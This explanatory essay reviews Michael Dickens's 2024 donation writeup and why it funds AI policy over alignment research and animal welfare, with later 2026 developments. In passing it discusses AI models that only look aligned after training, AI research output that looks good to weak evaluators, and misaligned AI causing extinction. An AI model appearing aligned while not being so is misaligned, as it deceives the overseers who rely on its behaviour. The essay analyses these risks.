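# Michael Dickens's 2024 donation writeup and its case for funding AI policy

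## Choosing the cause: from animal welfare to AI risk

Michael Dickens is an independent researcher and former software developer who writes about effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out by evidence and argument how their money or careers can do the most good. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Dickens (2024) said that the year's $40,000 in donations would go to a new cause. Dickens had previously given to animal groups and to academic research on priorities, but now ranked existential risk above both, and AI risk above other existential risks.

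Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Much of the concern about it comes from longtermism, the view that future people and animals matter a great deal and that, because there may be so many of them, influencing the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because it would prevent those lives.

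Effective altruists have long published the reasoning behind their donations. The forum hosts open threads for this, from *Where are you donating this year and why in 2019 open thread* (2019) to Tremlett's *Where did you donate this year?* (2025). One short entry in the 2025 thread listed just under $120,000 in donations, with 55% going to the charity evaluator GiveWell and 18% to climate groups, and gave hardly any argument. Dickens's post takes about 46 minutes to read and gives Dickens's credence (personal probability) for many of its claims. That makes it unusually easy to see which step a reader would have to reject to disagree with its conclusion.

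### A decade of not giving to x-risk

By 2024 Dickens had leaned toward longtermism and worried about x-risk for more than ten years, but had never donated directly to reduce it. For a while he gave to animal-focused groups that looked good from a longtermist standpoint, such as the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies start to extend moral concern to new kinds of beings. Later he funded global priorities research, the academic study of how to compare causes, particularly at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He describes this second choice as a way of avoiding the question: "pay them to think about cause prioritization so I don't have to."

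Dickens had several reasons for staying away from x-risk. Dickens thinks animals' total welfare today matters far more than humans' (credence 90%), and that animal welfare is more neglected than x-risk (also 90%), meaning it receives less money and effort relative to its importance. Talk of "human extinction" also seemed distasteful because it leaves out all other sentient creatures. And people who prioritise x-risk often disregard animals, which made Dickens distrust their reasoning about causes in general.

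*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* describes the people who work on AI risk differently. In its author's experience, many people in the AI safety community have done significant animal welfare work, and the community has thought more than animal welfare groups have about what superintelligence would mean for animals. Both accounts are personal impressions, and Dickens had already allowed for exceptions. His complaint was a reason to distrust certain people, but a weak argument about whether x-risk deserves money.

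Dickens acknowledges having believed for years that existential risk mattered more, but says emotional distaste had overridden that belief. The switch came when the danger began to feel closer. Dickens's P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, had not really risen, but misaligned AI now looked like Dickens's own most likely cause of death. A sceptical reader could reply that fear of dying can distort a ranking of causes just as distaste can, but in the opposite direction. The comparison between causes therefore has to rest on the arguments for each.

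### Animals and friendly AI

Dickens thinks that work on the long-run future of animals is important (95% confidence) and far more neglected than x-risk work that focuses on humans (99%), and says the same of research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The case for favoring x-risk rests on the premise that if people build friendly AI, the welfare of non-human beings is "likely to turn out okay" as well. Work on surviving AI would then achieve most of what an animal advocate wants from the far future. On that basis, Dickens thinks that the next dollar does more good in x-risk than in animal-focused longtermism, both if the two have equal funding (75%) and at 2024 funding levels (65%).

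The gap between those last two numbers is small. X-risk work already gets more money, and extra money tends to do less good the more a field has, so x-risk can only be the better cause at actual funding levels if it would also be better at equal ones. Dividing 65 by 75 gives Dickens's implied confidence, about 87%, that if x-risk is better at equal funding, it is still better at actual funding. That is high for someone who is 99% sure that animal welfare is far more neglected. Dickens responds that some of the most promising areas within x-risk remain poorly funded.

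Marcus Abramovitch, another donor, had argued the opposite in a writeup of 2023 donations. He wrote that few x-risk organisations are really short of money, and that several could spend much less and get about the same results. Dickens basically agrees, but replies that some do need more funding and that these are among the best. So the 65% depends on a later step, finding those organisations. A donor who could not find them, or who gave to the field at large, would have little reason to accept the figure.

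A 65% chance that x-risk is the better cause doesn't settle where to donate, because that also depends on how much better one cause is than the other. If animal work were slightly worse in those 65% of cases and vastly better in the other 35%, the same credences would favour animals. Dickens doesn't estimate these differences. The closest he comes is to judge that improving animal welfare today probably has good effects on the distant future, but that their expected value is modest compared with x-risk reduction because they matter only under certain conditions.

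### Ethics first or survival first

The case against global priorities research is different, because Dickens still thinks the research is worth doing. The difficulty is a dilemma about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Nobody can fully align AI without solving some foundational problems in ethics and other fields, because someone has to know what the system should aim at. But if nobody aligns AI, humanity goes extinct before it solves those problems. One proposed way out is a "long reflection", in which a superintelligent AI stays more or less on standby while people work out the philosophy. Dickens thinks this has problems but hasn't heard of anything better.

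Dickens chooses survival (70%), largely because of what money can change. The philosophical problems look so complex that there is essentially no chance of solving them before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, however much funding they get. A mostly friendly AI built without the answers might leave people able to find them afterwards. This softens the first half of the dilemma, but only if a partially aligned AI is good enough to live with and doesn't fix the wrong values in place.

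Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, questions that last condition, that a friendly AI would be good for animals (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A decade earlier, Dickens had expected a solution along the lines of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would presumably notice that factory farming is wrong. The methods companies use are more like giving the AI a list of virtues. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes animal welfare as one value among many, and Dickens guesses that an AI following it would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it serves. It is also not obvious that anyone should want an AI that takes such drastic steps on its own moral judgment.

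Dickens then put rough numbers on the future:

- 15% that alignment turns out to be fairly easy and something like current techniques works
- 15% that advanced AI takes a long time to arrive
- 15% that humanity deliberately decides not to build superintelligence
- 15% that nothing dramatic happens, perhaps because the whole framework is mistaken
- 40% that misaligned AI kills everyone

Long timelines or a deliberate halt would leave time for a deep solution, which Dickens gives an 80% chance of being good for animals. Current techniques get 50%. The chance that an aligned superintelligence is good for animals is therefore

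(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) / (30% + 15%) = 70%.

The 30-point gap between 80% and 50% is a fair measure of what is lost by skipping the ethics. In the comments, Charlie Guthmann disputed even the 80%, objecting that extrapolated human values might lead an AI to replace both humans and animals, since neither produces welfare efficiently. Dickens answered that an ethical superintelligence could leave the Earth alone and use the rest of the universe, giving up almost nothing.

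"Likely" in 2024 and 70% in 2026 are compatible, so the old premise still holds in a weaker form. How much weaker depends on how bad the bad futures would be. If extinction counts as zero for animals, a 70% chance of a good future outweighs a 30% chance of a bad one only if the bad future is less than about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good. Because farms exist only where people do, a future in which humanity kept its present tastes and spread through space might be worse than that.

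On 2 November 2026, Dickens published a post titled *An ASI that's bad for animal welfare is probably bad for humans, too* in the newsletter Philosophical Multicore. Dickens's March figures already imply this. They put the probability of an AI that kills everyone at 40% and of one that is aligned but bad for animals at 13.5%, so if the first kind also counts as bad for animals, about three quarters of the outcomes that are bad for animals are bad for humans too. This supports Dickens's 2024 choice, because preventing the human catastrophe would prevent most of the animal one. It would not prevent the remaining quarter, where specifically animal-focused work would have to justify its funding. Dickens has not changed the ranking in practice. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) calls the high-level prioritisation "mostly unchanged since last year", and in August 2026 Dickens still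 favoured a pause in frontier AI development.

### AI against the other risks

Dickens quickly ranks AI first among existential risks, relying mostly on other people's work. Dickens is 98% confident that natural risks are less worrying than those humans create, and 90% confident that climate change is not a serious existential threat, citing a report by the researcher John Halstead. Dickens is also 95% confident that engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction, having heard from biologists in the field that killing everyone with a pathogen would be very hard. Nuclear war is the closest rival, but Dickens is 85% confident that it also carries less extinction risk than AI. These comparisons cover only extinction. A pandemic or a nuclear war might well be more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and one of the sharper exchanges under the post was about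 how deaths on that scale relate to extinction.

It starts from a multiplication. A 30% chance of extinction from AI, times a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, gives a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. A commenter compared this with the record of war deaths, using a method familiar on the forum from Vasco Grilo's posts on whether war could cause extinction. The sizes of wars roughly follow a power law: the chance of losing at least a given share of the population falls by a constant factor each time that share grows tenfold. With a tail index of 1.60, the value in the exchange, the factor is 10 to the power 1.60, or about 40. Run backwards from extinction, the law makes the loss of at least a tenth of humanity 40 times as likely as the loss of everyone:

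6% × 10^1.60 ≈ 239%.

No probability can exceed 100%, so the commenter concluded that the 6% must be far too high. Under this power law, even someone certain that a tenth of humanity would die within the decade could put the chance of extinction at no more than 2.5%. Dickens accepted the arithmetic but argued that if a power law fitted to wars makes a reasonable-looking estimate impossible, it is the wrong model for AI.

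The calculation shows only that the 6% and the power law are incompatible, not which one to reject. But Dickens has the better argument for rejecting the power law. Wars usually end when one side has lost, and most stay small, which is why their frequency falls regularly with size. A superintelligence that meant to remove humanity would have no such reason to stop after killing a tenth of it. Applying the law to extinction also means extrapolating beyond the data. Rejecting the law does not make the 6% correct, though, because that figure is only as reliable as the 30% and 20% estimates behind it.

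### Timelines in 2024 and 2026

The 20% has gone out of date faster than the 30%. In November 2024 Dickens thought it unlikely, though "not unthinkable", that transformative AI would come within five years. He noted that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believed human-level AI could be one or two years away. Some forecasters have since moved much closer to Amodei's view. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Replacing the 20% with that range and keeping the 30% gives a chance of extinction from AI by then of between 10% and 20%.

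Others expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. This panel was forecasting a different milestone from the forecasters who expect a shorter wait. It also answered in April and May, before a run of AI results that autumn led several forecasters to shorten their estimates. Even so, a twenty-year disagreement is too large to be explained by differences in definitions and dates.

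The timing of AGI matters most for the causes Dickens left. The argument against global priorities research made an explicit exception for the case where AGI takes much longer than expected, and two more decades might be enough for philosophers to make progress. Slow work on animal welfare would also benefit from a delay. If AGI is only a year or two away, neither has time to produce results. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026), Dickens urges animal activists to take into account a technology that replaces human labour and judgment in every domain.

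## Choosing the kind of work: policy or technical research

A donor who wants to reduce AI risk can fund technical research on how to make AI systems safe, or work on laws and policy. Dickens chose policy and was 80% confident that it was the more promising of the two. He thinks alignment research will probably not succeed in time, but policy might. He also felt able to tell which policy groups were doing good work.

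### Will alignment research finish in time?

Dickens claims no expertise in AI. He got below-average grades in the three AI classes he took at university, and he doesn't know which kinds of alignment research are most promising, a question on which experts disagree. Some back prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI systems built with roughly today's methods. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at the 2016 post in which the researcher Paul Christiano made the case for it. Christiano argued that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that they wouldn't know how to align it, so he wanted researchers to start on that case right away. Other experts think alignment needs new paradigms, and Dickens leans toward that view (70%).

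For about a decade, Dickens had weakly believed that AGI would arrive before anyone solved alignment. He had hoped that technical research would become popular enough to catch up as the danger became more apparent, but by 2024 he had given up on this. The remaining hopes were that AGI is much harder to build than it looks or that alignment is surprisingly easy, and a donation can't make either true.

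Expert disagreement alone gives a non-expert reason to be unsure rather than pessimistic. Dickens concedes that two informed researchers could each write more than 100,000 words on the state of the field and reach completely different answers. But plenty of people who know the field share the worry. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the present ones, and they look to an aggressive policy response to prevent it. There is also concern inside the AI companies. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic. In it, evhub considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains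 very worried about future ones.

### Why policy started to look possible

Dickens used to be even more pessimistic about policy than about research. He became less so largely because of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and to be able to shut those models down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Dickens also cites surveys by the AI Policy Institute, which uses polling to press for AI regulation. Supporters of SB 1047 outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to one, and 56% of voters agreed that a significant slowdown in AI progress would be good, while 27% disagreed.

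Even though the bill was vetoed, it is a reason for optimism. Dickens had roughly believed that politicians would dismiss anyone who raised the subject, and a bill that reaches the governor's desk is good evidence against that. Mikhail Samin, who runs a small AI safety charity, called the governor's decision a coin toss in a comment on the post. The polls are weaker evidence, because people can tell a pollster they approve of a slowdown without caring enough to change their vote.

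The weakest part of Dickens's case is his claim to be a good judge of policy groups. He says he doesn't know much about policy and is relatively bad at understanding people, and for years he deferred to others with better social skills. Then some of those people were wrong about how the public would react to talk of extinction, and policy groups that cared a lot about their reputations produced poor results. This shows that the people he deferred to make mistakes, but not that he makes fewer. Later in the same post he calls himself unqualified to evaluate these groups and says he would rather delegate to an expert grantmaker, but could not find a suitable one. In a 2026 exchange under *Stop donating to AI safety research*, Dickens added that lobbying is opaque, which makes it harder to see who is doing a good job. Alignment researchers, by contrast, publish most of what they want others to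 judge.

### A donation as a deciding vote

Dickens built a rough quantitative model of the choice after making it. If its output had contradicted his choice, he would have changed the model, and he would have changed his mind only if no reasonable version fitted his beliefs. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions the choice depends on, and its output is not independent support for policy.

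The model treats a donation like a vote. A vote changes an election only if the other votes tie, so it is worth most when the race is close. Alignment has some unknown total cost, and a gift to research matters only if the world's spending would otherwise have fallen just short of it. Dickens's median guesses are that a solution costs about $100 billion and that the world will spend about $1 billion. For comparison, *How hard a problem is alignment* puts the cost of the Apollo programme at roughly $200 billion in current money.

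Dickens treats those guesses as very uncertain. The model gives the cost of alignment a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, so the true cost is as likely to be ten times the median as a tenth of it. The quartiles are $1 billion and $1 trillion, which leaves a 25% chance that alignment costs less than $1 billion, and therefore a real chance that modest spending is enough. If the guesses were exact, a gift of $40,000 would be worthless. If they followed normal distributions, it would be nearly worthless, because a normal distribution gives almost no probability to values far from its centre.

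A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose the cost follows this distribution and total spending is fixed at $1 billion. In powers of ten the quartiles are 9 and 12, which gives a centre of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 2.22. Spending is at the lower quartile, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.318. The chance that the cost falls in the narrow gap between $1 billion and $1 billion plus $40,000 is then

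0.318 / (2.22 × 2.303) × ($40,000 / $1 billion) ≈ 2.5 in a million,

where 2.303 converts powers of ten to natural logarithms. About one such gift in 400,000 would be decisive. That is a tiny chance, but not an absurd one to pay for if the prize is humanity's survival.

In the full model, policy is about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raise the ratio above 1,000. It falls below one if alignment has close to a 50/50 chance without government intervention, because research is then more likely to decide the outcome and regulation is less necessary. If the threefold ratio held in the simplified version, $40,000 for policy would need about a 7.5-in-a-million chance of securing rules that prevent the same catastrophe. Dickens explains the research estimate in some detail but says little about where the policy numbers come from. The voting logic also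 applies to policy, because a bill either passes or fails and most donations to its supporters don't change the result.

The simplified version also disagrees with Dickens on one important point. He notes that raising the lower quartile of the cost from $1 billion to $10 billion makes further spending on research worth roughly nothing. In the calculation above, the same change lowers the chance by only a quarter. Dickens's description of the model isn't detailed enough to reconstruct it, but one possible explanation is that the two figures mark a 90% range instead of the quartiles:

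| Range for the cost of alignment | Chance that $40,000 is decisive, if the ends are quartiles | The same, if the ends bound a 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | 2.5 in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| $10 billion to $1 trillion | 1.9 in a million | 0.05 in a million |

With a 90% range, narrowing it cuts the chance by about 97%, which someone might well call a drop to zero. A simulation that draws random values could also miss such a rare event. Either way, the ratios above 1,000 probably come from how much probability the model puts on very cheap solutions, and they are weak evidence of how well policy works. The $1 billion to $1 trillion range also has a median of $32 billion, which fits poorly with Dickens's stated guess of $100 billion. Only the narrower range, in which he finds research to be worthless, has a median that matches his guess.

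Dickens later dropped the voting approach. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) gives every dollar a proportional share of the credit instead, because modelling the tipping point "made the math weird". The model puts the chance of solving alignment at 12%, though Dickens's intuitive estimate is about 20%. It also rates work on making AI good for animals as 2.7 times as cost-effective for animals as general alignment work. Dickens concludes that advocating a pause in AI development beats the animal-focused work too, because it beats alignment research. That follows only if advocacy is more than 2.7 times as cost-effective as alignment research, and the 2024 ratio of three is barely above that.

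### Which kind of policy work

Policy work divides into policy research, which tries to find out what rules would be good, and policy advocacy, which tries to persuade officials or the public to adopt them. Dickens favours advocacy but admits he doesn't have much of an argument for this. He is 90% confident that advocacy is more neglected, and 70% confident that going from no regulation to mediocre regulation matters more than going from mediocre to good. He is only 50% confident that legislation to slow AI is easy to write. If it is hard to write, advocates could win political support but have no useful legislation to propose.

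He also prefers coarse rules soon to nuanced rules later. The right balance depends on P(doom) and on how soon transformative AI arrives. If waiting for better drafting adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, Dickens thinks the delay isn't worth it, since even economically stifling rules are not 1% as bad as extinction. He suspects many people miss this because they round small probabilities down to zero. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, already puts the risk over that period at 1%. Nuance may also achieve less than it seems to, because the ideal law would permit aligned AI and ban unaligned AI, and nobody can write that law without knowing how to tell them apart. And SB 1047 is already moderately nuanced, so legislators could reuse its text with almost no delay.

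Critics of coarse rules worry about government power and about rules that outlive their purpose. Dickens largely dismisses the first worry (95%). He thinks controls on AI chips as strict as those on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine, would be enough to slow and monitor the hardware. He is more worried that governments could keep restrictions in place after researchers have solved alignment, and notes that onerous regulation essentially stopped the development of nuclear power in the United States in the 1990s. He accepts this risk because a long delay would be much less bad than extinction. Someone with a low P(doom) would reasonably reject it.

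Dickens is 60% confident that persuading officials would do more good than persuading the public if both kinds of work had similar funding. Each official who changes their mind has more influence, but a larger share of the public is receptive, and politicians tend to follow their voters. Public protest has so little funding, however, that he rates it as the better use of the next dollar.

### Laws since the veto

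Later events support the view that AI safety laws can pass. Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes a similar New York law that takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identifies as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

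These laws are much weaker than what Dickens wants. He wrote in 2025 that his donations should increase the chance of a global ban on superintelligent AI that lasts until someone proves it safe. Disclosure and audits don't stop a company from building a more capable model. They could help later by giving governments the information and staff to do more, but their weakness is a reason to doubt the claim that mediocre regulation captures most of the benefit. For anyone who expects current methods to end in extinction, a rule that lets development continue at full speed is much closer to no rule than to a good one. The Illinois audits may also come too late, since they begin in 2028 and some forecasters think AI may outperform top experts at nearly everything by then.

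National policy has moved less. Leicht, in *The Flood*, calls American AI policy a mess, with executive orders that officials announce, reverse and then ignore. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) counts three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. One would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. Another would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Dickens wants, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The political prospects look better than in 2024, but there seems to be less time. The state laws show that policy can succeed, but they don't show that a marginal donation to policy does, because it is unclear how much donors contributed to any of this.

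### Alignment research since 2024

Two Anthropic publications give mixed evidence on prosaic methods. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test situations were very different from the advice training. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised test scores but did not improve results on separate audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So good behaviour can spread beyond the training examples, but developers can't count on it. That is a serious weakness in a method for controlling superintelligence,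 which would constantly face situations its training did not cover.

The prospect of AI doing the research is a bigger challenge to Dickens's pessimism. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, doubts that current techniques will carry over to true superintelligence, but thinks they only need to last until an AI can solve alignment itself. AI systems with only prosaic alignment have already proved the Riemann hypothesis, after mathematicians had failed for more than 160 years. In a related comment on the 2024 post, Scott Alexander suggested that survival might depend on how much of their AI systems' labour companies devote to alignment when progress is fastest. Dickens objected that this relied on several strong assumptions, including that alignment is basically easy and that AI takes off slowly. Alexander agreed that he was assuming a slow takeoff, but answered that whether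 alignment is easy mattered less than whether 10,000 copies of a future model would make more progress on it than one human genius. In the voting model, AI systems doing the research could greatly reduce the cost of a solution, and a $100 billion problem might become affordable.

The main difficulty is checking the work. Nobody can check a proposed solution to alignment the way mathematicians can verify a proof, and a mistake might come to light only after someone had used the solution to build a superintelligence. Halberstadt hopes that researchers can break alignment down into concrete mathematical problems. *rohinmshah's Shortform* compares using AI for alignment research at Google DeepMind to hiring: more capable hires get more done, but some may produce work that looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens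 (2026) treats the industry's reliance on AI for alignment research as a sign of failure and calls for safety standards like those in aerospace or cryptography, without which he thinks any success would be luck.

In October 2026 Dickens returned to the subject in a post on Philosophical Multicore, *How is "prosaic aligned AI" supposed to work?* The post starts from a vision in which an aligned AI restructures the whole accessible universe, which raises the standard that prosaic methods have to meet. Training that makes a model a decent assistant may not determine what it would do with that much power. Halberstadt's plan avoids this question only if the AI hands over a solution before anyone gives it that power.

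Prosaic research might even do harm. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, summarises the argument that companies need some alignment before they can deploy a model, so better techniques help them move faster, and may also prevent a small disaster that would persuade governments to act. Dickens's model leaves out this possible harm, and including it would favour policy further. Halberstadt replies in *Why I support prosaic alignment* that companies have too much money at stake to slow down for lack of good techniques, and would instead use makeshift fixes that work until conditions change.

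Halberstadt also strongly favours a pause, and the two kinds of work depend on each other. A pause would give researchers more time to solve alignment, but they would still have to solve it. Dickens argued in September 2026 that people will probably lift a pause too early and die as a result. Better research would make that less likely by finding solutions sooner and by showing when it is safe to continue.

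This makes the balance of funding more important than which approach could succeed alone. In September 2025 Dickens published a report on the AI safety landscape, focused on policy and advocacy. He describes its case for policy as similar to the 2024 one but more fleshed out. When he summarised his priorities that November, he said he chose policy because it is much more neglected than technical research. Unlike the 2024 argument, this one doesn't require alignment research to be close to hopeless, but it gets weaker as more donors reach the same conclusion.

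## Choosing a stance toward AI companies: cooperate or oppose

Dickens thinks some donations to AI policy work directly against others, whereas a donation to alignment research does not hinder one to policy. For example, one group may lobby to slow AI down while another helps a safety-minded company stay ahead, and funding either makes the other's work harder. Groups also disagree about whether to pressure AI companies or cooperate with them, and whether to talk openly about extinction or build political connections first. Dickens is wary of these conflicts because the people on the other side often share most of his values. But funding a group means funding its position, so he has to choose, and each time he chooses the more confrontational position.

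### Do safety researchers need the best models?

Companies that worry about AI risk have a standard reason for building advanced AI anyway: they need state-of-the-art models to learn how to align them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers could hardly make progress on them without access to such systems. Dickens has heard the same from people who work there, and gives four replies:

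- Models about three quarters as good as the best would serve nearly as well (90%).
- Companies could make deals to do safety research on each other's existing models (98%).
- Many promising kinds of alignment research don't need the best models (90%).
- Having the best models teaches a company as much about improving capabilities as about alignment (60%).

The second reply is the strongest, because it holds even if researchers need the best models. Rivals might refuse to share, but Dickens thinks a company should try hard to get a deal before it uses their refusal as a reason to race. The first reply is weaker, because it isn't clear what "three quarters as good" means, and researchers can't use older models to study a problem that first appears in the newest ones.

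Dickens also thinks that some researchers believe the argument partly because they enjoy building impressive models, and that Anthropic misled people about whether it would push capabilities forward. Anthropic says it finished its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That shows restraint about one release but doesn't address the complaint about the models that followed.

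If companies believed their own argument, Dickens says, they would:

1. temporarily stop AI development
2. learn everything they could about alignment from the current model
3. publish a report explaining how a stronger model would help their alignment work
4. have outside alignment researchers review the report
5. resume only if the reviewers strongly agreed that it was reasonable.

Anthropic's stated position is looser. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, whereas Dickens wants outside reviewers to. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, calls the post a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough.

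### Rules that companies would accept

A practical argument for cooperating with AI companies is that they are more powerful than safety advocates and would probably win a fight over a law. Dickens finds this moderately strong, but thinks it depends on how much good a company-friendly law would do. More powerful models are both more profitable and more dangerous, so he expects any rule that prevents extinction to cut into profits. He argues that advocates might lose if they fight, but will "definitely lose" if they let the companies have the rules they want. He is 80% confident that working against companies is better on the margin, even though he says he knows of no strong evidence either way.

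Events in September 2026 complicate this. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes how, on a Saturday morning, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. They also wanted the government to enforce a slowdown for everyone. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Companies can evidently support some rules that cost them money. A limit on everyone costs each company less than stopping alone, because its rivals have to stop too.

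This is still well short of what Dickens wants. In the November post, which Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It is also unclear whether friendly persuasion or public pressure moved the companies. Days before Amodei's call, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post with 170 million views, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, also quotes Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic and believed the company was trying its best.

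### What happened to people on the inside

Dickens supports his stance with five cases in which, he says, working within a company made things worse. The companies' accounts affect how strongly each case supports his stance.

OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. Dickens says it forced them to; more exactly, it threatened in the exit documents to take away equity they had already earned if they refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2024 that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. This is good evidence that a company can keep its critics quiet and that public exposure can make it stop.

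The promise of computing power is more damaging. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to a new alignment team, over four years. People often remember this as 20% of all its compute, which would have been more. *Fortune* reported that the team never came close to getting even this smaller amount. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups. Dickens believes the company lied about what it had promised.

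Dickens cites self-censorship as one reason Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023. Hinton said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, but added that Google had acted very responsibly. His case shows that a job can limit what someone says, but not that his years at Google made AI more dangerous.

The last two cases concern OpenAI's board. Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. He complained that the paper hurt the company while regulators were investigating it. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat. Dickens thinks the seat probably helped to get Altman fired in November 2023 for what amounted to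 disregarding safety. Altman returned within days, and Toner and another board member left. In its summary of a law firm's review, OpenAI attributes the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the two explanations overlap.

The cases show that insiders had less power than they expected, but not that they made things worse, and four of the five cases come from one company. Dickens doubts that other companies would be easier to influence, since Google and Meta are larger and harder to change. Anthropic might be an exception, but its founders already worry about extinction and build frontier models anyway, so he doesn't see what more influence would achieve.

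He also cites James C. Thomson's 1968 essay on how the United States got into Vietnam. Thomson described officials who kept putting off their dissent until they had more influence, and never used that influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, says he saw the same thing at the company.

Dickens concedes one possible counterexample. People who joined OpenAI to work on safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. RLHF made models better behaved, but he isn't sure it reduced existential risk. A model might only look aligned, and without RLHF, companies might have released models more cautiously for fear of embarrassing answers. In the comments, Greg Colbourn argued that RLHF wasn't a success for safety at all, because it made OpenAI's products profitable.

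### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, objected in a comment on the post that Dickens had selected cases where something bad happened and insiders had kept quiet. He argued that a fair test would also look for good things that happened because people gained power inside a system, which he thinks make up a significant share of all the good that has ever happened. In his examples, Lincoln ended slavery by winning control of a government that had enforced it, Jimmy Carter won the governorship of Georgia with racist votes and then turned against segregation, and academic consensus changes because dissenters get their PhDs and use the prestige. Carter is a better example than Lincoln, who ran for a party that openly opposed the spread of slavery, which looks as much like confrontation as patience.

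Alexander also asked what would have happened if nobody who cared about alignment had founded an AI company. He guessed that Google, Meta and Baidu would now be the leaders, with little interest in alignment, and that their AI would be one to five years behind the actual frontier. He wasn't sure whether the extra years would have been worth having those companies in the lead, since it was unclear what anyone would have done with the time.

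He was undecided overall, and listed what his answer depended on:

- how likely activism for a pause is to work
- whether anyone has a plan for using the pause
- whether campaigning now helps a later campaign or replaces it
- how much company goodwill advocates lose for each gain in the chance of a useful pause
- whether some advocates can stay friendly with companies while others attack them
- how much P(doom) differs between a world where companies feel well disposed toward alignment and one where they don't.

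He thought most about the last of these, since it could decide how much AI labour companies devote to alignment at the critical time. OpenAI's executives might have to choose between assigning 10% and 20% of their AI systems to alignment. If they associate alignment with their political enemies, they might choose 10%, and Alexander doubted that even five bills like SB 1047 would make up for the difference. He leaned toward activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it loses. He was most optimistic about preparing a pause campaign for later, when the danger would be obvious and companies could move their AI systems from capabilities to alignment.

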